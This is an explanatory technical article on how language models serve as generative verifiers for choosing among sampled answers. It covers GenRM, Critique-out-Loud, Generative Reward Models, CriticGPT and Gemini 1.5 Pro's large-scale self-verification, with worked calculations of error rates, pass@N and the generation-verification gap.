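# Generative verifiers and reasoning models as critics: how well language models check answers

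## How a language model checks an answer, and how checking is measured

A generative verifier is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer, writes out its reasoning about whether the answer is correct, and then gives a verdict. Developers use generative verifiers mainly because a language model's answers vary, and somebody or something has to choose among them. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so ten runs on the same question can produce several different answers, some right and some wrong.

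For some tasks, a program can check the answer. The proof checker Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, and unit tests run code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Most questions have no such tool, and nobody has an answer key when the model is in use. Asking a language model to check is then often the only practical option.

Language models are used as verifiers in the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation as an example: finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply proposed factors together. A mathematical word problem has no such shortcut, and a verifier may have to solve it again before it can judge the answer. Experiments are needed to find out how much easier checking is for a language model and whether longer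 written reasoning helps, and the results depend a good deal on what is measured.

### Generators and verifiers

The generator is the model that produces candidate answers. The verifier is a model that judges whether a candidate is correct, without being given the right answer. A single model can do both under different instructions. A critique is a written assessment of what is right or wrong in an answer.

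A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final output. The generator's solution usually contains one, and a generative verifier writes another about that solution. A reasoning model is one trained to write long chains of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning. This kind of training makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, for example by reaching the correct result.

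Verifiers come in three main kinds, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, set side by side:

- A trained scorer, or discriminative verifier, outputs only a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Developers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. The training penalty is −log r for a correct answer with score r, and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer with a score of 0.9 costs about 2.3 and one with a score of 0.1 costs about 0.1. Many authors call such a scorer a reward model.
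- A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with no extra training for the job. The user gives it the question and the answer and asks for a verdict.
- A trained generative verifier also gives its verdict as text, usually after written reasoning, but its developers have trained it on examples of checking.

The last two overlap. A prompted judge that reasons in writing is also a generative verifier, and Zhou and colleagues use the term for models with no special training. A scorer reads the answer once, while a generative verifier can use more computation by writing longer reasoning, or by checking the same answer several times and averaging the verdicts. This computation is called verification compute. Checking 16 candidate answers 8 times each already requires 128 pieces of written reasoning for one question.

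### Choosing among many answers

In best-of-N, the generator produces N answers and the user keeps the one with the highest verifier score. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier: the user keeps the most common final answer. Suppose 16 samples contain the right answer five times, one particular wrong answer seven times and various other wrong answers four times. Majority voting returns the wrong answer that appears seven times. A verifier could still select the right answer if it detects the mistake those seven samples share.

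Majority voting only works where answers are short enough to match exactly, which rules out proofs and essays. Where it works, it takes little computation and is hard to improve on. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) report in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that improving on it took 10 to 128 times the computation per question in earlier work.

A selection method can pick a correct answer only if the generator produced one, so its accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is about 56% in 16 tries (1 − 0.95^16) and over 99% in 100 tries.

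Researchers estimate pass@N from a larger pool of samples because a single batch of N would give a noisy figure. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard formula. If a pool holds M answers to a problem, C of them correct, the chance that a random batch of N contains no correct answer is the number of ways to choose N from the M − C wrong ones, divided by the number of ways to choose N from all M. Pass@N is one minus that chance, averaged over problems. For one problem with 20 answers, 2 of them correct, and batches of 5, the estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%.

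Pass@N, the ceiling on accuracy when a verifier picks one of N answers, can overstate a model's ability. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives at least one correct answer in 16 tries about 99% of the time. Some of the correct answers that Pass@N counts are therefore lucky, and a careful verifier might rightly object to the reasoning behind them.

### What the verifier's error rates imply

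Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Users most want to know how likely an accepted answer is to be correct, which depends on both rates and on how often the generator's answers are correct.

Let p be the generator's accuracy. A fraction p of its answers is correct and the verifier accepts a fraction TPR of those, so correct accepted answers make up p·TPR of the total. A fraction 1 − p is wrong and the verifier lets through a fraction 1 − TNR of those, so wrong accepted answers make up (1 − p)(1 − TNR). The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

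p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)).

Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (its TPR) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its TNR). Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 36 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. So 36 of the 54 accepted answers, or two thirds, are correct. This is well above the original 40%, but a third of the accepted answers are still wrong, even though the verifier's TPR and TNR average 80%.

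The same result can be expressed in odds. The generator's odds of being right are 40 to 60, and acceptance by the verifier multiplies them by TPR/(1 − TNR), here 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives 2 to 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. In this example, catching errors matters more than sparing correct answers. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% increases the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 67% to 69%, while raising the TNR from 70% to 90% increases it to 86%.

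The formula does not include the number of samples, so drawing more of them does not change the share of accepted answers that are correct. With 1,000 answers from the same generator, the verifier accepts about 360 correct and 180 wrong ones, and the share is again two thirds. More samples only raise the chance that the verifier accepts something. Checking each answer more thoroughly can raise the share. If a second check made its mistakes independently of the first, and the user required both checks to accept the answer, the ratio would rise from 3 to 9 and the share to 86%. Two checks by the same model are probably not independent, since the model can misread the question the same way twice, so the real improvement would be smaller.

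Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that retrying until an answer passes a check may not let a weak model match a strong one. They had models write short programs, used the limited unit tests of two common benchmarks as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a strong model, on a single attempt, so no number of retries could close the gap. The verifiers were tests, not language models, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

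They also gave a correct program a value of 1 and an accepted wrong one a penalty of some multiple of that. The best number of attempts was then often five or fewer, even when computation was not counted. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. In the worked example above, a penalty of 2 for each accepted wrong answer would cancel the benefit of using the accepted answers.

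The formula pools all answers, whereas a user picks one answer per problem. Suppose that the 40% average comes from two problems, one that the generator solves 80% of the time and one that it never solves. With the same verifier, 92% of the accepted answers to the first problem are correct, and none of the accepted answers to the second are. The average over the two problems is 46%, but the formula gives 67%. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute the share separately for each problem before averaging. When the verifier rejects every answer to a problem, they use the generator's own accuracy.

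The other qualification is that best-of-N ranks answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. Picking the top score from a larger pool amounts to setting a stricter threshold, so TPR and TNR change with N. More samples help if the highest scores go mostly to correct answers but can do harm if they go to wrong answers that look convincing, so one has to measure the effect of increasing N.

### Two meanings of the "generation-verification gap"

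Researchers often summarise all this in a single number, the "generation-verification gap". Unfortunately they use the name for two different quantities.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the improvement in a generator's average accuracy after its answers are reweighted by the verifier's scores. In the simplest case, reweighting means discarding every answer that scores below a threshold. Zhou and colleagues use a clearer name, verification gain, for the same kind of difference, which is the accuracy after the verifier's selection minus the accuracy of a single sampled answer.

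Saad-Falcon and colleagues define their gap as pass@N, the highest accuracy that selection could reach, minus accuracy after selection. It is the share of problems for which the generator produced a correct answer but the selection missed it. This gap could be called the selection shortfall.

A large verification gain reflects well on the verifier, while a large selection shortfall reflects poorly on it. Saying that a method "narrows the gap" is therefore praise only under the definition of Saad-Falcon and colleagues. Both definitions are still in use, and *The Future of Facts* (2026), which has the term in its subtitle, cites both papers.

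An invented pair of models shows how easily one can go wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 40% | 70% |
| Pass@16 | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy after selection from 16 | 60% | 78% |
| Verification gain | 20 points | 8 points |
| Selection shortfall | 20 points | 7 points |

The gain and the shortfall are both smaller for Model B. Model B is right more often to begin with, which leaves less for selection to add, so its smaller gain does not mean that it checks worse. Its smaller shortfall does mean that selection makes better use of its samples. Selection misses an available correct answer on 7 problems in 100 with Model B, compared with 20 with Model A. Among the problems where the model produced at least one correct answer, selection picks a correct one 92% of the time for Model B and 75% for Model A.

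Even this overstates how much the two models differ as verifiers. Gain and shortfall add up to the gap between single-answer accuracy and pass@N, which is 40 points for Model A and 15 for Model B. Selection recovers half of that gap for Model A and 53% for Model B. Model B's shortfall is smaller mostly because it generates better answers, and it is barely better at checking them.

Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own measure, noting that a generator with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point and that its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. They therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the distance to a perfect score. A rough calculation from the averages in the table gives a relative gap of 33% for Model A and 27% for Model B, so Model B does worse by this measure. However, the relative gap takes 100% as its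 ceiling, which no verifier can reach if the generator never solves some of the problems.

The shortfall depends heavily on N, the number of samples per problem. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 128 competition-style mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@N rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while accuracy after selection, by majority voting or a reward model, rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. The shortfall thus grew from about 42 to 57 points, although the selection method had not become worse. Shortfalls at different N are hardly comparable, and a reported gap of either kind is hard to interpret without the three accuracies behind it. The size of both gaps in current models has to be measured (see "Measuring whether a model verifies better than it generates").

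### Where the interest came from

Researchers first became interested in written critiques because they worried about relying on human judges. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, which works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones. The problem of supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge is called scalable oversight. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model could help by pointing out flaws. OpenAI presented the work in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) as a step towards using AI to help people supervise AI on difficult tasks.

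The researchers trained models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. People who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Since the extra flaws might have been spurious, the researchers also had writers plant a misleading error in some summaries and record it. Readers who saw critiques found the planted error 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers who didn't.

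Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model on one scale: writing answers, telling good answers from bad, and saying what is wrong with them. For the first, they took the average quality of a single answer. For the second, they sampled two answers and kept the one the model judged less likely to contain a flaw. For the third, they sampled two answers, had the model criticise each, and kept the one with the less severe critique, with a human deciding whether each critique was valid. The difference between the second figure and the first is what is now called a verification gain, with N = 2.

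That difference was generally positive, except where models could not do the task at all. The comparison between judging and criticising gave mixed results. On summaries and a logic puzzle, models picked better answers by judging, which suggests that they detected flaws they did not state. On addition and reading comprehension, they picked better answers by criticising. The difference on summaries stayed about the same as models grew. However, it is not clear evidence of hidden knowledge because, according to the paper, a model might have recognised a careless writer by style and marked the summary down without finding any flaw in it.

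OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained this GPT-4-family model on human ratings of its critiques. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one, so that later raters knew what a good critique should mention. Raters preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases involving errors that models had made naturally. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it 60% of the time.

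CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than human reviewers did. Critiques that listed more problems included more real bugs but also more false alarms. Similarly, a stricter checker rejects more wrong answers and more right ones, which raises TNR but lowers TPR. Contractors who worked with the critic made fewer false claims than the critic alone, while catching a similar number of bugs. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short programs and did not measure whether better reviews led to better models.

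In both projects, a person read the critique and could reject a bad one. Best-of-N with a generative verifier has no such human check, so a false objection can prevent a correct answer from being selected.

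## GenRM: training a verifier to write out its reasoning

Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a verifier called GenRM, short for generative reward model, in August 2024. Verifiers for best-of-N were usually scorers, trained to output only a number. Zhang and colleagues instead trained language models to write a step-by-step check of a solution, followed by a verdict on whether it is correct. No person reads these checks, so the training has to make them accurate, and much of the method is about producing good training examples.

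### From a score to a "Yes" or "No"

At each step, a language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The main baseline scorer takes the problem and solution as input and uses the logit of only one special token. It converts this logit, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z). A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95. Training then applies the two logarithmic penalties given earlier for correct and wrong answers.

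The simplest version of GenRM is trained by next-token prediction, like any other language model. Each example consists of a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", followed by "Yes" if the solution is correct and "No" if it is wrong. The loss is −log of the probability that the model assigned to the correct word. After training, the verifier scores a solution by the probability it assigns to "Yes".

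This is similar to training the scorer. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "Yes" and "No", the probability of "No" is about one minus the probability of "Yes", and the penalties are about the same as the scorer's. The score is still a sigmoid, now of the difference between the logits of the two words. One would therefore expect similar accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues found that this direct version did about as well as the scorer or slightly better. The advantage of answering in words is that the model can write out its reasoning before it answers.

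### Reasoning before the verdict

The full version of GenRM writes a rationale, a step-by-step check of the solution, before it answers "Yes" or "No". The training target is the rationale followed by the verdict, and the penalty is the sum of −log probability over all of these tokens. If a rationale is 200 tokens long, the verdict is only one of about 200 terms in the sum, so the training mostly teaches the model how to write checks.

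The score is again the probability of "Yes", but now it also depends on the rationale that the model has just written. A mistake in the rationale can lead to a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K rationales for the same solution and average the results:

score = (1/K) × the sum, over the K rationales, of the probability of "Yes" after each one.

They use K = 32 unless they say otherwise. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. If three rationales give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, a vote would return "Yes", while the average is 0.6. The average is more useful for best-of-N, where the verifier has to rank solutions that might all get a majority of "Yes" votes. Checking 16 solutions this way takes 512 rationales, which requires a lot of compute (see "Solving against checking on a fixed compute budget").

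In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he saves 20% by bundling them. The task is to work out how much he saves by cancelling cable. The proposed solution misses the word "each" and calculates the bundle's price as 80% of $10, or $8. Adding Netflix gives a total of $18 and an incorrect saving of $42. The bundle actually costs 80% of $20, or $16, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

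The scorer gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. GenRM's rationale marked the bundle price as incorrect, calculated the right price of $16, and ended with "No". GenRM's average score over 32 rationales was 0.0015. All 32 must have led to the same verdict, because a single confident "Yes" would have raised the average to about 0.03. In best-of-N, the scorer would have ranked this solution above almost any correct one.

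GenRM's score was less decisive on an algebra problem about the equation of a line, where the solution contained an arithmetic slip. The scorer gave the solution 0.827 and GenRM gave it 0.438. GenRM's score is below 0.5, which correctly marks the solution as wrong, but it suggests that many of the rationales did not identify the slip. Best-of-N can still succeed in such a case if a correct solution scores higher. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples do not show how often GenRM finds an error that the scorer misses.

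### Where the training rationales came from

A program wrote the rationales for two of the tasks. It checked each letter in turn when the task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and compared neighbouring words when the task was to sort a list alphabetically. These rationales contain no mistakes, so the two tasks show what the method can do under ideal conditions.

No such program exists for GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math word problems. Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems. They compared the final answers with the answer key, then kept at most 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions per problem. This gave them labelled solutions but no written checks.

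Asking a model for the checks and keeping those that reach the right verdict can let in bad ones, because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Suppose it understands 20% of the solutions well enough to judge them and guesses on the rest. It will reach the right verdict on 60% of all the solutions, and two thirds of the checks kept will be based on lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues report that checks filtered in this way were often poor.

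They made the task easier for the model that wrote the rationales:

1. They gave Gemini 1.0 Pro the problem, the solution to check, and a reference solution that reaches the correct final answer. The prompt told it to grade like a maths teacher and to use the reference to find any erroneous step.
2. They dropped every rationale with the wrong verdict. They also dropped all rationales for a solution unless more than half of them agreed with the answer key, because widespread disagreement suggests that the label is unreliable. A solution can, for example, reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.
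3. They fine-tuned the verifier on the problem, the solution and the rationale, without the reference, since the verifier would have no reference when in use.

Any model-written solution with the right final answer can serve as the reference, so the method needs an answer key. It doesn't need human-written checks or a stronger model, because Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales. Showing Gemini the reference significantly improved the resulting verifiers. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, perhaps because errors in individual rationales then matter less.

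The prompt labelled the reference "Expected Answer", and the rationales often repeated that label. The trained verifiers write it too, although they aren't given an expected answer, and follow it with their own calculation, as with the $16 in the streaming example. So GenRM seems to check a solution largely by solving the problem again and comparing the results. This is a little disappointing if one hoped that checking would be much easier than solving, at least for word problems.

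It also means that a correct verdict can come with a poor explanation. In one published example, a solution about two people's ages makes a mistake in an early equation and arrives at 44. GenRM's rationale accepts that equation, then separately works out the right answer, 24, and attributes the difference to a later step. In another, the rationale rejects a solution because √53 is supposedly a prime number, when it is 53 that is prime. Filtering by verdict does not remove such errors from the training data because it does not check the individual steps (see "ThinkPRM: finding the wrong step with long reasoning").

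### Learning to solve while learning to check

Zhang and colleagues trained GenRM on solving problems as well as checking solutions. The total loss is

L(checking) + λ × L(solving),

where both terms are ordinary next-token penalties. For the checking term, the model sees a problem with a solution and learns to produce the verdict, with or without a rationale. For the solving term, it sees only the problem and learns to produce a correct solution. The weight λ was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the string tasks.

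Adding the solving term made the verifiers better on every task, though too much of it made them worse. This fits the impression that GenRM checks partly by solving the problem again. Models trained to check solutions as well as write them generated better solutions, as measured by pass@N, than models trained only on correct solutions. The improvement was larger on the string tasks than on GSM8K, where the rationales contained mistakes.

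### How much GenRM improved the choice of answers

The verifiers were fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Google's family of small open models. Zhang and colleagues used a model with 2 billion parameters (2B) for the string tasks and models with 2B to 9B for mathematics. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated the mathematical solutions, and Gemma 2B generated those for the string tasks. Within each task, every verifier chose from the same solutions, so differences in accuracy come from the verifier alone. The scorer was also a strong baseline, because the researchers searched over a wider range of training settings for it than for GenRM.

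On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the test problems with a single answer. Using the 9B GenRM to choose among 16 answers per problem raised this to 93.4%, a verification gain of about 20 points. This was higher than the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both much stronger models than Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Accuracy on the string tasks rose from 5% to 45.3%. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for lists of five or six. A figure of 45.3% may look like poor checking, but it was close to pass@N. On most of the remaining problems, Gemma 2B had simply produced no correct answer. Zhang and colleagues express GenRM's advantage over the scorer as

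(accuracy with GenRM − accuracy with the scorer) / (pass@N − accuracy with the scorer),

which is the share of the scorer's selection shortfall that GenRM removes. On the string tasks that share must have been close to 100%.

The verifiers, trained only on GSM8K, were also tested on MATH, a set of much harder high-school competition problems. Using GenRM to choose among 32 solutions still raised accuracy on 500 of these problems from 28% to 44.6%, which was also better than majority voting. GenRM matched the scorer's best-of-32 accuracy with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. However, checking five solutions 32 times each takes 160 written rationales, so using fewer solutions does not necessarily reduce computation.

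Zhang and colleagues also combined the verifier with majority voting, using a weighted vote in which each solution counts in proportion to its score. In the earlier example of five right answers against seven that share a mistake, the right answer would win by 4.0 to 2.8 if the five averaged a score of 0.8 and the seven averaged 0.4. On MATH, a weighted vote with GenRM's scores needed 2.5 times fewer solutions than one with the scorer's to reach the same accuracy. On GSM8K, weighting raised accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.5%, and the researchers suspect there was little room left to improve.

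They then tried the verifiers trained on GSM8K on the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions:

| MMLU subject | Single answer | Chosen by the scorer | Chosen by GenRM | GenRM's margin over the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 1.3 points |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% | 3.1 points |
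| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 points |

Most of the benefit here comes from having any trained verifier. On high-school mathematics, the scorer provides 22.6 of the 23.9 points that GenRM gains over a single answer. Written reasoning accounts for a larger share of the gain on college mathematics, 3.1 of 8.5 points. GenRM's lead over the scorer grows from elementary mathematics to abstract algebra, as one would expect if reasoning helps more where errors are harder to see. But these are only four subjects, the table gives no margins of error, and a difference of half a point might well be chance.

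These results all come from 2024 models on easy benchmarks. Gemini 1.0 Pro got 27% of GSM8K's grade-school problems wrong, which made much of the headline gain possible, and a stronger generator would leave less room for improvement. The comparison with the scorer is more likely to carry over to stronger models and harder problems than the size of the gains is, but it also needs testing there.

### A small trained verifier against a larger prompted judge

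To test whether a verifier needs special training, Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge solutions. The prompt was nearly the same as the one used to write the training rationales, but left out the reference solution. The model wrote 32 rationales per solution, as many as GenRM did, and the majority verdict was used.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted as a judge, did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers, even though it is more capable than any of the Gemma models. On GSM8K this held for all three sizes of Gemma, down to 2B. Gemini 1.0 Pro had also written the rationales the Gemma models were trained on. It evidently checked solutions better when it had a reference solution, and the Gemma models learned from those better checks.

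This result calls for some caution. The Gemma verifiers were trained on thousands of GSM8K problems, whereas the judge had no special training. If the judge's majority verdict was only "Yes" or "No", it also could not rank two solutions that both passed, while GenRM's average score could. Still, GenRM also did better than the judge on MATH, where it had no training either. For models of that generation, training made up for a large difference in general ability.

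### Critique-out-Loud: a critique that feeds a score

At about the same time, two other teams built verifiers that write before they judge. Both worked mainly on preferences (which of two responses to a request is better) rather than on whether an answer is correct. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the numerical score but had the model write a critique first. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, had the model compare two responses in writing and name the better one. They call their method GenRM too.

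| | Zhang and colleagues | Ankner and colleagues | Mahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A problem and one solution | A request and one response | A request and two responses |
| Judgment after the written reasoning | Probability of "Yes" | Number from a separate scoring head | Token naming the better response |
| Source of the training text | Gemini 1.0 Pro, shown a reference solution | Llama-3.1-405B, then the model itself | Mainly the model itself |
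| Filter on the training text | Right verdict only | None | Sorted by right and wrong verdict |

A language model's final layer turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. Ankner and colleagues added a second output, called a reward head, which turns the same internal state into a single number, the score. Their model first writes a critique of the response through the ordinary output. The reward head then computes the score from the request, the response and the critique.

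They trained the head on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 points higher than B, this probability is 88%. The penalty is −log of the probability given to the preferred response, so it depends only on the difference between the two scores. A second penalty term maintains the model's ability to write critiques.

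Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, wrote the first critiques. Ankner and colleagues fine-tuned their own model on these, had it write new critiques of the same responses, and trained the reward head on the new ones. Training the head on the large model's critiques instead lowered average accuracy by 5.60 points for a model with 8B parameters and by 3.03 points for one with 70B. In use, the head receives the smaller model's critiques, so it needs to be trained on critiques of that kind.

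On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better, verifiers that wrote a critique before scoring were more accurate than ordinary scorers by 4.65 percentage points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. The improvement was smaller in a best-of-N test, where each kind of verifier chose among 16 responses to open-ended requests. The responses chosen with critiques won a larger share of comparisons against another model's responses, by 1.84 percentage points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. Llama-3.1-405B judged those comparisons and had also supplied the preference labels for training, so the test measures agreement with that model more than with people.

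Extra checks helped this design much less than they helped GenRM. Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques improved accuracy only on reasoning tasks, and by at most 0.70 points. On those tasks, the benefit was consistent only for responses of one or two sentences. For longer ones, accuracy declined after eight critiques. GenRM kept improving with more rationales on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because nobody had filtered the critiques for correctness, which they expect to produce poor checks on reasoning tasks. Averaging does not remove an error that many critiques share.

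### Generative Reward Models: learning from right and wrong judgments

Mahan and colleagues wanted a model to learn from its own reasoning, without a stronger model or reference solutions. They started from the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), an earlier method in which a model attempts questions and trains on the reasoning that led to right answers. In their version, the question is which of two responses is better, and the right answer is the preference recorded in the data. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All scores for verifiers that reason in writing come from a majority vote over 32 samples.

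Training only on the successful reasoning did not improve the model's agreement with recorded preferences. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, the trained model agreed 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.75% for the same model when it was only prompted to judge. Zhang and colleagues had warned about this filtering method, and the reason may be the same. With two responses to choose from, half of all guesses are correct and so pass the filter.

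The version that worked also used the failures. For each pair of responses, Mahan and colleagues matched reasoning that led to the right choice with reasoning that led to the wrong one, and trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO). Let w be the log of the ratio between the new and the original model's probability of writing the successful reasoning, and l the same quantity for the failed reasoning. The penalty is

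−log(1/(1 + e^−β(w − l))),

where β sets how strongly the difference counts. The penalty falls as the successful reasoning becomes more likely relative to the failed one. A lucky guess can still end up on the winning side, but the model now also learns which reasoning to avoid.

This raised agreement on UltraFeedback to 73.9%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry scorer trained on the same data. On RewardBench, which the model had not trained on, it reached 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for a version trained to name the better response without reasoning and 77.8% for the prompted judge (75.18% elsewhere in the paper). So written reasoning had no advantage over a scorer on familiar data but some advantage on new data.

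The contrast was sharper for models trained on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, code and logic problems. Scorers did best on held-out pairs from the same set, with about 94% accuracy compared with 90.2% for the model that reasons. But on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry scorer did worse than chance, and the model that reasons reached 87.2%. The scorer had presumably learned features that mark good responses in UltraInteract but mislead elsewhere.

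On the other parts of RewardBench, such as chat and safety, the prompted judge scored 78.0%, more than any model trained on UltraInteract. The trained model that reasons scored 75.0%. Training a verifier on one kind of task can thus make it somewhat less accurate on others. Zhang and colleagues tested GenRM only on the string tasks and mathematics, so their results do not show whether it has this problem.

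Like Zhang and colleagues, Mahan and colleagues also tried giving the model a hint. They revealed which response was better, had a model write a justification, and trained on that. The resulting judge matched the DPO version on familiar data but scored below the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect that the justifications differed too much from what the model would write unaided. Training only on GPT-4's reasoning also gave poor results, scoring 62.6% on UltraFeedback. Using GPT-4's reasoning for only the first round, then training on the model's own reasoning in later rounds, recovered most of the loss.

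That explanation does not easily fit GenRM, because the Gemma verifiers learned from text that Gemini had written with a reference solution in view and still did well on the harder problems in MATH. The kind of hint may matter, since a model given a reference solution can check each step against it instead of making up reasons to fit a bare verdict. Mathematical problems also have one right answer that the verifier can work out for itself, which is often not true of a preference between two responses. Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own attempts, and Zhang and colleagues named it as a promising next step (see "Heimdall: training a long-reasoning verifier by reinforcement learning").

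## Gemini 1.5 Pro checking its own answers at scale

In the GenRM experiments, small trained verifiers checked answers better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did with only a prompt. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested how well a newer model could do without such training if it used far more computation. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check each answer up to 50 times, without outside tools.

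### How the search works

1. The model writes 200 answers to the question.
2. It checks each answer 50 times. Every check ends in a verdict of correct (1) or wrong (0), and the average of the 50 verdicts is the answer's score.
3. The search normally returns the answer with the highest score.
4. If the top three answers score within 5 percentage points of one another and disagree on the final answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The search then returns the answer that wins the most pairings.

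Each check is a long conversation in which the model first rewrites the answer as a theorem with lemmas (smaller supporting claims) and proofs, assuming for the moment that the answer is right. It then goes through the proofs sentence by sentence and lists suspicious claims. For each claim, it works out whether the final answer depends on it, tries to prove it, and then tries to prove a corrected version. An error counts as fatal only if correcting it changes the final answer or breaks the argument, so an answer with minor errors can still pass.

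A check on a hard problem takes about 13,000 tokens, so the full 10,000 checks take 130 million tokens, or about $650 per question at the prices of the time. On most benchmarks, the researchers cut this cost by about 70% by first checking each answer 10 times and dropping those that scored below 0.2. They also kept at most 15 answers with the same final result. Using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, for the checks reduced the cost to $12 per question. The section "Solving against checking on a fixed compute budget" covers whether the money would be better spent on generating more answers.

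### What the checking gained

Zhao and colleagues used four benchmarks: MATH, one 2024 paper of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME, a hard high-school contest), LiveBench's mathematics questions, and LiveBench's reasoning questions. The LiveBench pass@200 figures below combine its separate question types.

| Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote of 200 | Self-verified choice from 200 | Pass@200 | o1-preview, single answer |
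|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 6.7% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| MATH (500) | 85.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 85.6% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 52.0% | 59.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% | 65.5% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 45.0% | 53.6% | 69.3% | 97.9% | 67.9% |

Self-verification did better than majority voting on all four benchmarks, though only by seven questions out of 500 on MATH. Voting over 1,000 answers instead of 200 made almost no difference. One AIME problem shows why more votes don't help. Of the 200 answers, 124 gave the result as 1, and a single answer gave the correct result, 601. The verifier scored the correct answer at 98% and none of the 124 wrong ones above 36%.

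The selection shortfall was still large on LiveBench Reasoning, at about 29 points. Lucky guesses inflate pass@200 there because one type of puzzle has only eight possible answers.

With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have roughly matched o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, though o1-preview answered only once. The claim that Gemini surpassed o1-preview attracted the most attention, but the evidence for it is thin. Gemini led by one question on AIME, four on LiveBench Math and two on LiveBench Reasoning, all from a single run. The o1-preview scores are published figures. When the researchers ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 26% on AIME but 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, well above Gemini's 69.3%. Gemini's lead on MATH was much larger, but majority voting would have been enough to beat o1-preview there.

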